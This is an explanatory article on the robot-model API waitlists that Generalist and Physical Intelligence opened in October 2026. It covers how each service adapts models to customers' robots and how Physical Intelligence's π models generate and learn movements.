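# The Generalist and Physical Intelligence robotics API waitlists of October 2026

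## What did the two companies open on 13 October 2026?

On 13 October 2026, two robotics startups, Generalist and Physical Intelligence, each opened a waitlist for outside developers seeking API access to the company's newest robot models. An API lets a developer's program use a model that runs on the provider's computers. Both companies build robot foundation models, which are large models trained on many tasks, and often on many robots, as a starting point for particular jobs.

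Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), dated 13 October, announces a beta of the company's Pi API, which lets customers upload recordings from their robots, adapt a model to them and run the result from the company's servers. Generalist posted only two undated sentences on its home page, saying that it was "expanding access to GEN-1.5", its newest model, and inviting readers to join a waitlist. The date is therefore less certain for Generalist, and nothing public indicates that the two companies coordinated their timing. It is natural to infer that Generalist will also provide access through an API, but its notice doesn't use the word, and as recently as July 2026 the directory API Evangelist found no public developer API or documentation from the company.

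Developers who join a waitlist cannot use the model yet, and Generalist has not said when it will start admitting them. Physical Intelligence had let a small number of companies use its API before the announcement, so its waitlist is for a working product that already has users. Two weeks after the announcement, its home page still invited developers to join the waitlist. Such waits can be long. Google's most capable robot model had by then been behind a waitlist for more than a year.

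### The two companies

Former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and Berkeley founded Physical Intelligence in 2024, according to Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026). Karol Hausman, the chief executive, was a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. Chelsea Finn works on robot learning at Stanford, Sergey Levine is a professor at Berkeley, and Lachy Groom came from the payments company Stripe, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). AI Engineer, a site that profiles AI organizations, lists seven founders, the other three being Quan Vuong, Brian Ichter and Adnan Esmail. The company's stated aim is a model that will control any robot to do any task. It names its models with the Greek letter π, starting with π0 in October 2024.

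Generalist was also founded in 2024. Its founders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid Atlas and the four-legged Spot. API Evangelist credits them with work on ChatGPT and several of Google's robot models. The chief executive is Pete Florence. The investor Lonsdale interviewed him about the company's plans in *Ep 161* of his podcast. Generalist calls its models GEN-0, GEN-1 and GEN-1.5.

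Neither company's business depends on a robot of its own. Physical Intelligence adapts its models to machines that its partners build or buy. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, points out that Generalist has no humanoid to show off, unlike Figure, a better-known startup, and instead tries to train one underlying intelligence for robots of different shapes. Hardware makers also have an interest in this arrangement. The arm manufacturer Elite Robots advertised in a July 2026 press release that GEN-1 ran on its arms.

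### Programming a robot and training one

In conventional robot programming, an engineer who wants a two-armed robot to fold a towel writes out each movement. The left gripper moves above the left corner, lowers, closes and lifts, the right gripper does the same on its side, and then the two bring the corners together. Factories use programs like this, which work very well as long as the part is in the position the program was written for. But a towel dropped on a table lands differently every time, so the engineer also needs code to find the corners in a crumpled heap, to reach a corner that lies underneath, and to handle a gripper picking up two layers of cloth. Li describes the result in older robot demonstrations, where robots moved slowly in a fixed setting and could fail as soon as someone shifted an object or swapped a tool.

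The alternative is to learn the behavior from examples. This approach trains a *policy*, a function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. The towel robot's policy takes in the current camera images and arm positions, outputs the next movement for both arms, and then repeats the process with new images. Nobody has written a rule for the hidden corner. If the policy handles it, that is because training has shaped the function to respond to images of half-buried corners with movements that dig them out.

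Most of the examples are *demonstrations*, which are recordings of a task being done, by a person or by a guided robot, from which a model learns. For the towel, a worker might use a control rig to steer the two arms remotely, which is called teleoperation, while the system stores the images and movements together. The worker will sometimes fumble a corner and pick it up again. These recordings are useful because a policy trained only on perfect folds has no example of how to recover from a bad one.

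What the policy learns depends on the robot's *embodiment*, meaning its arms, hands, joints and cameras. If the towel robot had longer arms, the same fold would require different joint angles, and if it had suction cups instead of two-fingered grippers, it couldn't pinch a corner. Some skill carries over between bodies. Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model folded clothing with two industrial arms, although all its folding demonstrations came from much smaller, hobby-grade ones. But the model had already trained on the industrial arms for other tasks, so only the combination of those arms with folding was new.

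A policy trained only on towel demonstrations would learn only about towels and one robot. A robot foundation model does the broad part of the learning once, across many tasks and machines, so the developer of the towel robot starts from a model that has already learned something about how to reach, grip and let go. *Fine-tuning* means training such a model further on data from one robot or task, here the towel demonstrations. Sacra's *physical intelligence* profile, a piece of market research, makes the commercial case that developers can adapt a shared model instead of designing every behavior from scratch.

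With *hosted inference*, the fine-tuned model runs on the provider's servers while the robot sends observations and receives actions. The towel robot photographs the table, sends the images to a data center, and receives instructions for its next movements over the network. The robot therefore needs a good connection but not a powerful computer of its own.

This technology partly resembles a chatbot's, as the next part shows, but a robot model produces movements instead of text. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad sentence, whereas each robot movement changes the scene that the next one must deal with. If the gripper drags the towel off the table, the model's next input is an empty table. The training data also differs. The web contains an enormous amount of text that people wrote for other reasons, but hardly anyone records the joint positions of two robot arms unless they mean to train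 a robot.

The distinction between the two kinds of model blurred further in 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, to a cheap robot arm and a set of brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams considered the picture astonishingly good by the fifth attempt. Painting is an easier test than handling a slipping towel, because the painting doesn't change while the model thinks.

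### RT-2 and the people who built it

The idea that a language model could move a robot goes back to Google, which announced PaLM-E in March 2023. PaLM-E was a 12-billion-parameter model for robots that could interpret images as well as text. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains that PaLM-E could only write instructions in English, such as "move the blue block to the left", and was too large for the robot's onboard computer. It ran in the cloud instead, and a second, smaller model on the robot translated its instructions into motor commands. Roboticists call this kind of model an embodied reasoning model, meaning one that interprets scenes and plans steps but leaves the motor commands to another system.

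RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023, did not need the second model. Google trained the large model to output numbers instead of sentences. The robot sent a camera image and a question about what to do next, and RT-2 returned a short string of numbers. Three set the position of the gripper, three set its angle, and one set how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated dozens of times for a single task. RT-2 was too big to run on the robot, so it ran in a Google data center and sent its commands over the network. This was an early case of hosted inference, which Google used for its own robots.

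RT-2's training on web data helped it move objects. Google's researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter next to photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although none of the robot recordings in its training data involved her. The older RT-1, which had 35 million parameters to RT-2's billions, had learned from teleoperation alone. rayansmalik writes in *Startups to Join* that it could follow an instruction about a red cup without any concept of what a cup was. An order to "move the trash" was harder still, because a robot has to identify what counts as trash and where it goes, which demonstrations alone do not teach.

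Google called RT-2 a vision-language-action model, or VLA, meaning a model that takes camera images and a language instruction and outputs robot movements. The name stuck, and the cost of robot data remained the main difficulty. Google had built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots, and its workers spent 17 months steering them through more than 130,000 recorded tasks. Each robot averaged about 590 recordings a month, and all the data came from one type of robot doing kitchen chores.

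Both startups grew out of this work. Hausman was on the RT-2 team and later said the Taylor Swift test was when it "clicked" for the group that knowledge from the internet could connect to robot motion. He was one of five roboticists who left Google to co-found Physical Intelligence. Generalist's founders include contributors to PaLM-E and RT-2. According to the newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, Physical Intelligence starts from an existing model that Google had trained on images and text, which continues RT-2's approach. Generalist instead trains its GEN models from scratch and presents them as a step beyond VLAs.

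### Why a robot API is harder to offer than a text API

In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) wrote that someone with an idea for an app that needs to understand language can call an existing model and have the core of the product working at once, but that robotics is "not like this, yet."

The reason is that language models all work with a common format, text. A law firm and a game studio both send text to a language model and get text back, so the provider can serve them with one model without tailoring it to either. Robots share no such format. Physical Intelligence showed several machines in its October announcement, including a wheel loader that fills dump trucks in Utah and a two-armed robot, Axol, that smooths the edges of parts for its own assembly. RT-2's seven numbers suit one arm with one gripper. Two arms described the same way need fourteen, and a wheel loader needs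 a different set of commands because it has a bucket to tilt and wheels to steer.

Even two customers with identical arms may not be able to share a policy. If one towel-folding robot has a camera above the table and another has cameras on its wrists, the overhead camera shows the whole towel at a fixed size, while the wrist cameras show a patch of cloth that grows and swings in the image as the arms move. A policy trained on the overhead images is unlikely to work on the wrist images. The customers may also want different folds. A hotel may want towels in thirds with the hem hidden, while a laundry wants them in quarters, and an image of a towel doesn't show which fold is wanted. A written instruction can specify the fold, but not how hard a particular robot's grippers can pull on a particular cloth.

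So the provider usually needs data from the customer's own robot before the model is much use on it. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because people will buy a robot only once it is useful, making it useful takes data from that exact robot, and the data appears only once enough people use it. Dream Labs is a rival that promotes its own model as the solution, so it has an incentive to stress the problem, but Physical Intelligence describes much the same burden. Developers can download its earlier models, π0 and π0.5, which reduce the data and effort that a new robot requires. They must still supply the computing power and build the data pipelines to adapt the models, which the company calls "difficult in their own right".

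A robot API therefore needs some way to adapt the model, which a text API can often do without. Physical Intelligence lets customers fine-tune the model. Generalist expects that GEN-1.5 can often pick up a task from a single demonstration lasting a few seconds. The demonstration is given to the model as input, with no further training, a technique Generalist calls physical prompting.

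## What does each API let a developer do?

Physical Intelligence describes using the Pi API as a loop in which the developer uploads data, fine-tunes a model, runs it on the robot, and uses the failures to decide what to record next. Generalist has been less specific about its API, and most of what outsiders can infer about it comes from the company's research on GEN-1.5.

### The Pi API, step by step

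The loop starts with an upload. The company's outline of the workflow specifies neither a file format nor a minimum number of recordings, but robot recordings tend to contain the same kinds of data. For a two-armed machine like the towel robot, each recording consists of video from every camera, a log of joint and gripper positions, the operator's commands, and a line of text naming the task. If the robot logs fourteen numbers fifty times a second, half a minute of folding produces 1,500 rows, plus the video. The rows and the images have to line up. If the camera's clock runs a fifth of a second behind the arms' clock, each image is paired with slightly wrong joint positions, and a policy trained on them may close the gripper at the wrong moment. Hosted training won't fix this fault, because it is in the recordings before they are uploaded.

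Next the developer starts a fine-tuning run on machines that Physical Intelligence manages. The run adjusts the parameters of the company's own model until the model, given the recorded images, outputs roughly the movements the operator made.

It is unclear which model this is, because the announcement refers only to the company's "latest models" and "a π model". The newest model on Physical Intelligence's home page is π0.7, from April 2026, so it is the most likely candidate, though the company could be serving one it hasn't written about yet. Physical Intelligence claims that the latest model on the API learns from less data and performs better for its partners, but it gives no figures and doesn't name the model it is comparing against.

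The company also plans to keep replacing the underlying model as it trains better ones. Developers get improvements without doing the research themselves, but a warehouse that has spent a week testing a policy will want to keep that exact policy. A newer base model might pack boxes better on average but drop an awkward box that the old one handled, so the warehouse would have to test again. The outline of the workflow doesn't cover how long a fine-tuned model stays available after the company moves to a newer base. Someone who downloads π0.5 avoids this problem because the file stays on their own disk.

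To run the fine-tuned model, the robot's software connects to what the company calls a hosted gateway, its entry point for hosted inference. Robot models commonly return an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future movements, so the robot can keep moving until the next reply arrives.

The robot still needs controllers, the low-level software that carries out the movements, keeps the arms from hitting the table, and brings everything to a safe stop if the connection drops. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence listed what a robotics developer then had to build before starting on the application, and put controllers first, ahead of data pipelines and trained models. The October announcement doesn't list controllers among the burdens that the API removes, so developers probably still have to provide them.

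Most of the applications Physical Intelligence shows, in countries including Japan, Switzerland and the United States, ran through the hosted service. The others may have run on a computer beside the robot. Some users had trouble with their network connections.

The developer then tests the policy on the real robot, again doing most of the work. In its early collaborations, Physical Intelligence ran into varied failures, including an inside-out garment, an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop and a manufacturing part that landed in the wrong position. The fix was much the same each time. If a robot folds nine shirts in ten but fails on the inside-out ones, the developer turns twenty shirts inside out, records an operator turning them right side out, adds these recordings to the old ones and trains again. Recording more ordinary shirts would add little, because the policy already handles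 those. For the misplaced part, the new recordings would begin with the part in the wrong place.

A short test can miss a high failure rate. If a robot succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds *n* times in a row with probability *pⁿ*. A robot that succeeds 86% of the time therefore has about a 5% chance of completing twenty attempts in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a video of twenty clean runs doesn't rule out a policy that fails one time in seven. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 attempts without a failure, which takes five hours at a minute per attempt. The count starts again after each retraining, because a policy trained to handle inside-out shirts may have got worse at ordinary ones.

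The API doesn't obviously make this part any easier. According to the workflow diagram's caption, developers should use "evaluation data" to guide the next round, but neither the caption nor the text around it mentions a tool that scores the runs or picks out the failures. The service does shorten the time between deciding what to record and having a new policy to try. That is still a gain for a small company, which would otherwise need someone who knows how to train large models to attempt the first round.

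### Four days of deburring

The announcement's clearest example of a customer using the API alone is Almond, a San Francisco company that makes Axol, a two-armed robot for people who develop robot AI. Almond wants Axol to eventually build itself, and one small part of that job is deburring the spacers that go into each robot. Spacers hold two parts a fixed distance apart. Cutting or drilling them tends to leave burrs, thin ridges of leftover material along the edges, which can keep a spacer from sitting flat.

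In the video, which plays at normal speed, Axol deburrs spacers using a model that Almond's team obtained after what Physical Intelligence calls "iterating with the Pi API for four days". Deburring is a sensible task to try with a learned policy because the tool has to follow an edge, pressing hard enough to remove the burr without cutting into the part. Small errors in how the robot picks up a spacer also shift the edge, which would throw off a fixed program.

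The caption doesn't describe the four days one by one. If Almond followed the loop in the announcement, someone steered Axol's arms through the job repeatedly, uploaded the recordings, started a training run and then ran the resulting policy on the robot. The first policy presumably made some recurring mistake, such as missing the far side of the spacer or fumbling the turn. The team would then have recorded more examples of that step and trained again. Four days allow only a handful of rounds if each training run takes most of a night, and more if it takes an hour.

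Four days is short for this kind of work, and the figure is the announcement's best evidence that the service saves time. But it covers only the time spent iterating with the API. Almond already had a working robot with cameras, and most likely a way of steering it, because it sells Axol to people who need those things. A factory that had just bought its first arm would have to set all of this up first. The task is also forgiving, because Almond chooses how the spacers arrive, can run the robot on its own bench, and loses only one cheap part when the robot makes a mistake.

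The caption also omits the results a manufacturer would ask for first: the success rate, the number of spacers, the time per spacer, and a comparison with a person doing the same job. Workshops can already deburr small parts in bulk, for example by tumbling them in a drum with abrasive stones, so a robot that finishes spacers one at a time isn't necessarily an improvement. We learn more from this case about how quickly a team can set up a new skill than about whether the skill is worth having.

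### Who did the work

Physical Intelligence gave Almond and other companies early access to find out whether they could improve their robots' autonomy on their own. The other companies listed are Argon Robotics, Chef Robotics, Deft, Dream Machines, Formic, Foundry, Frontier Machines, General Instinct, Intuition.dev, Omakase, robot.com, Ultra and Yondu. The list also includes a hackathon.

The announcement's other group worked closely with Physical Intelligence, which wanted to see how well its models would adapt to different machines and industries. The group consists of Actor, AgRobotics, CloudChef, Ultra, Weave and an unnamed dairy partner. Actor automates heavy machinery, and its wheel loader loads material into a dump truck on a commercial job in Utah with no operator inside the machine.

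A wheel loader is very different from a pair of arms on a bench, so it is a good test of whether one company's models can adapt to different machines. But Actor had help from the model's developers, so it doesn't test the API as an outside developer would use it. The announcement doesn't break down who did what. The model's developers may have chosen which recordings to use, changed how the model represents the loader's controls, or helped the engineers work through failures. A construction company that joins the waitlist and uploads recordings from its own loader might not get the same result.

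The two groups overlap somewhat. Ultra appears in both, and Actor's logo accompanies the hackathon entry. The announcement doesn't say whether Ultra's close collaboration came before or after its use of the API by itself, but whichever came first presumably helped with the other. For the early-access companies, "on their own" could mean anything from no contact with the provider to a shared chat channel where its engineers answered questions every day.

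Physical Intelligence selected a small number of companies to use the API and chose which of their robots to show. It says it was impressed by how quickly they started making progress, but it is describing its own customers, and it doesn't say whether other companies tried the API and gave up. Footage from fourteen companies is decent evidence that the service works for more than one kind of robot, but it isn't enough to estimate how often a new customer succeeds.

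For Actor, as for Almond, the caption gives no success rate or number of attempts. A customer would also want the autonomy rate, the share of working time or tasks that a robot completes without human help. The same few seconds of video could come from a loader that needs help once every ten scoops, which would keep a person busy all day, or from one that needs help once a week, which might let one person look after several machines. The phrase "without any operator inside the machine" also doesn't rule out someone watching from outside with a remote control, which would be a reasonable precaution around dump trucks but would change what the customer saves. The video also runs at twice the loader's actual speed.

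### What Generalist has put on offer

Generalist's notice names GEN-1.5 but gives few other details. As of 2 November 2026, Generalist's blog index listed no post about an API or a waitlist, and the top entry was still its August research on GEN-1.5.

Generalist writes in its notice that it is "expanding" access, which suggests that someone already had it. In April, Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that selected partners could get early access to GEN-1, the previous model. The waitlist might lead to a self-service product like the Pi API, where a developer signs in and starts uploading, or it might be a way to choose the next few partners, each of whom would work with Generalist's engineers. The waitlist is open to anyone, which fits a self-service product somewhat better, but developers planning a project around GEN-1.5 can't count on getting one.

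It is also unsettled whether developers will prompt the model, fine-tune it or do both. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes both methods, and an API for prompting would be quite a different service from one for fine-tuning.

Physical prompting with one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds had an average success rate of 59% over ten short tasks. Fine-tuning the model instead, for ten training steps on five minutes of recordings (about 50 demonstrations of six seconds each), raised the average to 83%.

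A robot that fails four times in ten is no use on a production line. Generalist presents prompting as a quick way to reach a base level of performance that further training can improve, and it reports that GEN-1 exceeded 99% on tasks it had been trained on more fully. A developer with a commercial use in mind would therefore probably want both methods. Prompting could show within minutes whether the robot has any ability at a task, before anyone spends a day recording demonstrations. If Generalist offered only prompting, the service would be good for research and demos but hard to build a business on.

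Prompting would be easier to provide than fine-tuning. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so a single copy of GEN-1.5 could serve every customer. Fine-tuning produces a slightly different model for each task, and the provider has to store each version and load the right one when a robot sends a request. The training itself would take little compute, at ten steps per task.

The size of the model's input would limit what the developer could demonstrate, however. GEN-1.5 takes in 30 seconds of experience at a time, including both the prompt and the robot's recent observations. A 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds for those observations, and two demonstrations of that length would leave only six. Generalist has put two demonstrations into one prompt, so that the robot unzipped a pouch and then took money out of it. Folding a towel could easily take longer than 30 seconds, in which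 case the developer would need to cut the demonstration into short pieces or fall back on fine-tuning. All ten tasks in Generalist's experiments were simple and short.

An ordinary phone video generally won't work as a prompt, because the model needs the movements along with the images. Generalist's researchers recorded their prompts with a pair of handheld grippers or took them from the robot's earlier runs. In some cases the model also copied a person's bare hands filmed by the robot's cameras, and for some tasks a recording from a simulator was enough. If Generalist supplied the grippers to customers, a worker could teach a task without knowing how to steer a robot, but nothing public indicates whether it will. It is also unclear whether customers would get the drag-and-drop screen that Generalist's staff use to choose demonstrations for the prompt, although it looks like something a customer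 could use.

Generalist writes that GEN-1 works with "a broad range of end effectors", meaning the grippers, hands or tools at the end of an arm. This is encouraging for a developer with an unusual gripper, but GEN-1 is the previous model, and the statement doesn't cover which arms the new one will run on. The Elite Robots advertisement is also about GEN-1 and covers only one manufacturer's arms.

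Where the model would run is equally uncertain. Generalist could host it in a data center, as Physical Intelligence does, or install it on a computer next to the robot. Running it locally would avoid the network problems that some Pi API users had, but the customer would need suitable hardware, and Generalist would have to give the customer a copy of its model, at least in some locked form.

### Price, data and admission

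Neither company appears to have published a price for its API, although a rival, Dream Labs, has. How developers are charged matters as much as the amount. A charge for each training run would discourage the repeated small corrections that the Pi API is built around, while an hourly operating charge would be most expensive for robots that run overnight.

The uploaded recordings may be the more sensitive issue, because they can show the inside of a customer's factory and how its staff work. Physical Intelligence writes that the more people use its models, the more it learns about how to improve them. That could mean only that it studies where the models fail, or it could mean that it also trains the next shared model on customers' recordings. In the second case, a company's data would help everyone else on the platform, including its competitors. Chef Robotics and CloudChef, whose names both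 suggest kitchen work, are already users, and each would have reason to care which is true. Generalist's customers would face the same question about any demonstrations they upload.

"Not found" in the table means only that no public statement was found. The waitlist forms or the contracts with early customers may well cover some of these points.

| | Physical Intelligence | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
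| Model | The "latest" π model, which the company doesn't name; π0.7 is the newest on its home page | GEN-1.5 |
| Input required | Recordings from the developer's robot; minimum amount not found | Not found for waitlist users; in research, one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, or five minutes of recordings |
| Method of adaptation | Fine-tuning, repeated after each round of tests | Not found for waitlist users; the research used physical prompting and brief fine-tuning |
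| Place of inference | The company's servers, through a hosted gateway | Not found |
| Supported hardware | No list found; examples include a two-armed robot and a wheel loader | No list found; GEN-1 worked with many kinds of gripper and ran on Elite Robots arms |
| Price | Not found | Not found |
| Data terms | Not found | Not found |
| Admission | Waitlist, after early access for a small number of companies; criteria not found | Waitlist; selected partners had early access to GEN-1; criteria not found |

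## How do Physical Intelligence's π models work, and what have they achieved?

Physical Intelligence's main π models follow the design it introduced with π0 in October 2024. A vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the web, processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the vision-language model's output to produce movements. Later models learn from messier data, keep a short memory and accept more detailed instructions, but they generate movements in much the same way.

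### Turning noise into a movement

RT-2 produces one short string of numbers for each camera image, which suits an arm that moves a few inches at a time. A two-armed robot folding a towel needs fourteen numbers for each step and up to fifty steps a second. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that outputs 50 steps at once, called an action chunk. For the towel robot, that is 700 numbers describing the next second of movement.

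The model generates movements by *flow matching*, a relative of the diffusion methods that generate images. It starts with random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a movement. This lets it learn from demonstrations that differ. Suppose half the operators started a fold with the left corner of the towel and half with the right. Depending on the random start, the model can end up at either corner. A network that learned the average of the demonstrations would move to the middle of the hem, where no operator ever gripped.

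To train the model, the developers take an action chunk *A* from a demonstration, along with the observation *o* that the robot had at that moment: the camera images, the instruction and the joint angles. They draw a block of random noise *ε*, the same size as *A*, and a number *τ* between 0 and 1, and mix the two blocks:

*x* = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

When *τ* is 0, the mixture *x* is pure noise, and when *τ* is 1, it is the demonstrated movement. The network receives *x*, *τ* and *o*, and outputs *v*, which specifies how far and in which direction to shift each number in *x*. The straight route from the noise to the demonstration is *A* − *ε*, so training minimizes the loss

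*L*(*θ*) = E ‖*v*(*x*, *τ*, *o*) − (*A* − *ε*)‖²

Here *θ* is the network's parameters, which determine *v*. The squared double bars sum the squared errors over all the numbers in the chunk, and E averages over demonstrations, noise and values of *τ*. Black and colleagues print the target as *ε* − *A*, but under their own update rule that sign would move the numbers away from the demonstration.

When the robot is working there is no *A* to aim for. The model starts with fresh noise at *τ* = 0 and applies the same update ten times:

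new *x* = *x* + 0.1 × *v*(*x*, *τ*, *o*)

After each update, *τ* rises by 0.1. Suppose one of the 700 numbers starts at −0.4 and the right value is 0.8. The correct shift is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2, so each step adds a tenth of that, 0.12, and the number reaches 0.8 after ten steps. The steps vary more in a real run, because several movements are still possible at the start and the network's directions become more definite as the noise decreases. Black and colleagues trained more heavily on the noisier mixtures because they reasoned that the hard part is working out from the observation roughly what the movement should be.

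Only the action expert, which has 300 million of π0's 3.3 billion parameters, runs at all ten denoising steps, which avoids ten slow passes through the full model. On a consumer graphics card, π0 took 46 milliseconds to process the images and instruction, and 27 milliseconds for all ten steps. Most of the robots carried out half of each one-second chunk before the model generated another.

π0 also has a simple solution to the lack of a common format for robots. Each step of a chunk has room for 18 numbers, enough for the largest machine in the company's data, which has two arms, two grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down. Smaller robots use the slots they need and leave the others at zero. This let the company train one model on about 10,000 hours of its own recordings, from seven robot setups and 68 tasks, along with public data from 22 robots. It doesn't make a wheel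 loader's controls equivalent to an arm's, and the model still has to learn what the numbers mean on each machine.

### What π0 could do

Black and colleagues first tested π0 on five tasks from its training data, with ten attempts at each and partial credit for unfinished work. Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024) reports average scores of 1.0 for folding a T-shirt that started flat, 0.97 for clearing an easy table, 0.88 for clearing a harder one, 0.79 for bagging groceries and 0.75 for taking toast out of a toaster. Two earlier models, OpenVLA and Octo, scored near zero after training on the same data.

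The gap partly reflects the choice of tasks. OpenVLA can't output action chunks, which puts it at a serious disadvantage on tasks that need fast, continuous motion. When the researchers trained it on data from a single type of arm, its score on the easy table rose from 0 to 0.34. Ten attempts are too few to rule out a high failure rate, even on the shirts.

The fine-tuning results matter more to someone adapting a model to a new job. Fine-tuning took about five hours of recordings for the simplest tasks and 100 hours or more for the most complex. In one experiment, a robot had to put a plastic container in a microwave. With an hour of data, π0 did much better than models designed to learn from small datasets, but with five hours it did about the same. The broad training helped most when data was scarce, as it is for most companies joining a waitlist.

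After fine-tuning, π0 also earned more than half the available points on each of several long tasks, including packing eggs and assembling a cardboard box. That was impressive in 2024, but the scoring gave credit for partly completed tasks, and a factory needs the whole task done.

### Unfamiliar rooms

The next main model, π0.5, came out in April 2025. Physical Intelligence describes its advance as "open-world generalization", meaning that it could control a mobile robot cleaning up an unfamiliar kitchen or bedroom. The towel robot's task is different because its table and cameras stay in the same place.

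Part of the approach was to break instructions into smaller steps. "Clean the kitchen" doesn't specify a movement, so a high-level policy looks at the scene and gives the action expert a smaller instruction, such as "open the fridge door". When that step is done, the high-level policy issues another. π0 had used a similar arrangement for some long tasks.

The company also changed its training method to protect what the vision-language model had learned from the web. The action expert starts out untrained, so its early errors are large, and corrections based on them could damage the larger vision-language model it is attached to. In the newer method, the larger model learns from a text-like version of the movements, while the action expert learns by flow matching and its corrections don't reach the larger model. When the robot runs, it uses only the action expert's output.

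Physical Intelligence's later experiments show how much room π0.5 left for improvement, though outside tests are a better guide to how it performs on other people's robots. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of models on 14 sequences of instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. Each sequence had three to six steps, such as tidying items or wiping up a spill. π0.7 followed considerably more of the instructions than π0.5 or π0.6, an intermediate version with a larger vision-language model.

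### RECAP and learning from practice

A policy that only imitates demonstrations tends to fail because small errors accumulate. If the towel robot's gripper closes a centimeter from the corner, the fold comes out crooked. The next camera image then shows a crooked towel, which few demonstrations contain, so the next movement is likely to be worse. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) states that, in practice, it is fairly easy to get a robot to succeed half the time but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

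The company responded with RECAP, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying a task and learning from the outcomes. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The robot first attempts the task many times with its current policy, and people label the outcome of each attempt. An operator can also take over when the robot makes a mistake, and the recorded correction shows how to recover from a situation that this particular policy gets into.

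The team then trains a second model, the value function, to estimate from the images and instruction how many steps remain before the robot finishes the task. These estimates help identify which movement caused a failure, which may not be the last one before it. For example, a robot making espresso might struggle to fit the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into the machine because the robot picked it up at a bad angle much earlier.

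Suppose that before the robot grasps the portafilter, the value function estimates 400 steps to go. Fifty steps later, it estimates 300. The robot has used 50 steps to get 100 steps closer, so the *advantage* of its actions is +50. If the estimate had risen to 420 instead, the advantage would be −70, and the grasp would show up as a mistake even though nothing had visibly gone wrong yet.

In the last stage, the team trains the policy on all the recordings, labeling each movement by whether its advantage was good or bad. Discarding the bad movements would be simpler but would lose a lot of data about how the objects behave. When the robot goes back to work, the team always sets the label to "good". The team can then repeat the cycle with the improved policy.

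After practice, the model more than doubled both its success rate and its number of successes per hour on espresso, one of the hardest tasks. Physical Intelligence puts the final success rate above 90%. Its robots also folded 50 unfamiliar pieces of laundry in a home new to them, and assembled and labeled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. Amin and colleagues report that the longest espresso run lasted 13 hours, but the company describes a working day from 5:30am to 11:30pm in its post, which is 18 hours. The longer figure may include pauses or refer to another run.

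But practice required separate demonstrations, robot time and people to judge the attempts for each task, and it produced a model specialized in that task. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own recordings through the Pi API is doing the first, less demanding part of this work, so its results will probably be closer to those of the model before practice.

### Memory

A robot cannot do some tasks using only the current camera image. If a recipe calls for two scoops of coffee beans, a picture of the grinder may not show whether the robot has already added one. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced Multi-Scale Embodied Memory (MEM), which it describes as long-term and short-term memory for tasks that take more than ten minutes.

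The short-term part carries over into π0.7. For each camera, the model can take in up to six earlier frames, a second apart. An encoder compresses these frames to take up no more space in the model's input than a single image. The frames cover only the last few seconds, but for some tasks the high-level policy also receives a list of the instructions it has already issued, which can go back much further.

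Ai and colleagues tested this on tasks where the robot can't tell what to do next from the scene alone. It had to add exactly two scoops of beans, find an object in a drawer and put it on the table, or place three mugs on a coffee machine one after another. In the mug task, each mug goes back to the table after its turn, so the robot has to keep track of which one is next. π0.7 matched or outperformed versions of π0.6 that the company had fine-tuned separately for these tasks.

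### Telling the model how to do it

π0.7, from April 2026, has about five billion parameters, of which 860 million are in the action expert. Its main change is in the prompt. A π0 prompt contained a short description of the task. A π0.7 prompt might give the task as peeling vegetables and the current step as picking up the peeler, then ask for a run of 8,000 time steps, a quality of 5 out of 5 and no mistakes. It also specifies whether the model should control the joints directly or the position of the gripper.

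These labels let the company train on many hours of clumsy demonstrations, failed attempts and tests of older models that it would otherwise have had to discard. A model trained on all of this without labels would learn a mix of good and bad work. With the labels, it can learn what clumsy folding looks like and still fold well when the prompt specifies quality 5. The labels are similar to RECAP's good and bad labels but cover more aspects of the job.

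A well-controlled experiment supports this explanation. Ai and colleagues ranked their laundry demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and the whole set, both with and without the labels. Adding lower-ranked data could make folding worse without labels, but with them performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell. This matters to a business with ordinary operators, whose recordings will include a lot of fumbling.

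π0.7 matched the success rates of the π\*0.6 specialists on espresso, laundry and box building without any fine-tuning, and it was faster than the specialists on boxes and the more difficult laundry. But its training data included the recordings those specialists had made while practicing. When the researchers left out the recordings that robots had made on their own, performance dropped on every one of these tasks. So π0.7 is good at espresso partly because an earlier model spent a long time practicing espresso. A customer who wants to deburr spacers can't count on the same head start.

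The prompt can also include pictures of what the cameras should show a few seconds later. A picture of the gripper on the fridge handle shows how to grip it, a detail missing from an instruction to open the fridge. A separate image model with 14 billion parameters generates these subgoal images from the current view. Ai and colleagues asked a robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when all its training examples went from fridge to microwave. The subgoal images were critical to getting the robot to reverse the direction.

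They also take a lot of computing power. A new set takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end data center chips, and the system requests one every four seconds, or sooner if the instruction changes. The robot keeps moving while it waits. π0.7 itself takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to produce a chunk on one such chip, using five denoising steps, compared with ten for π0.

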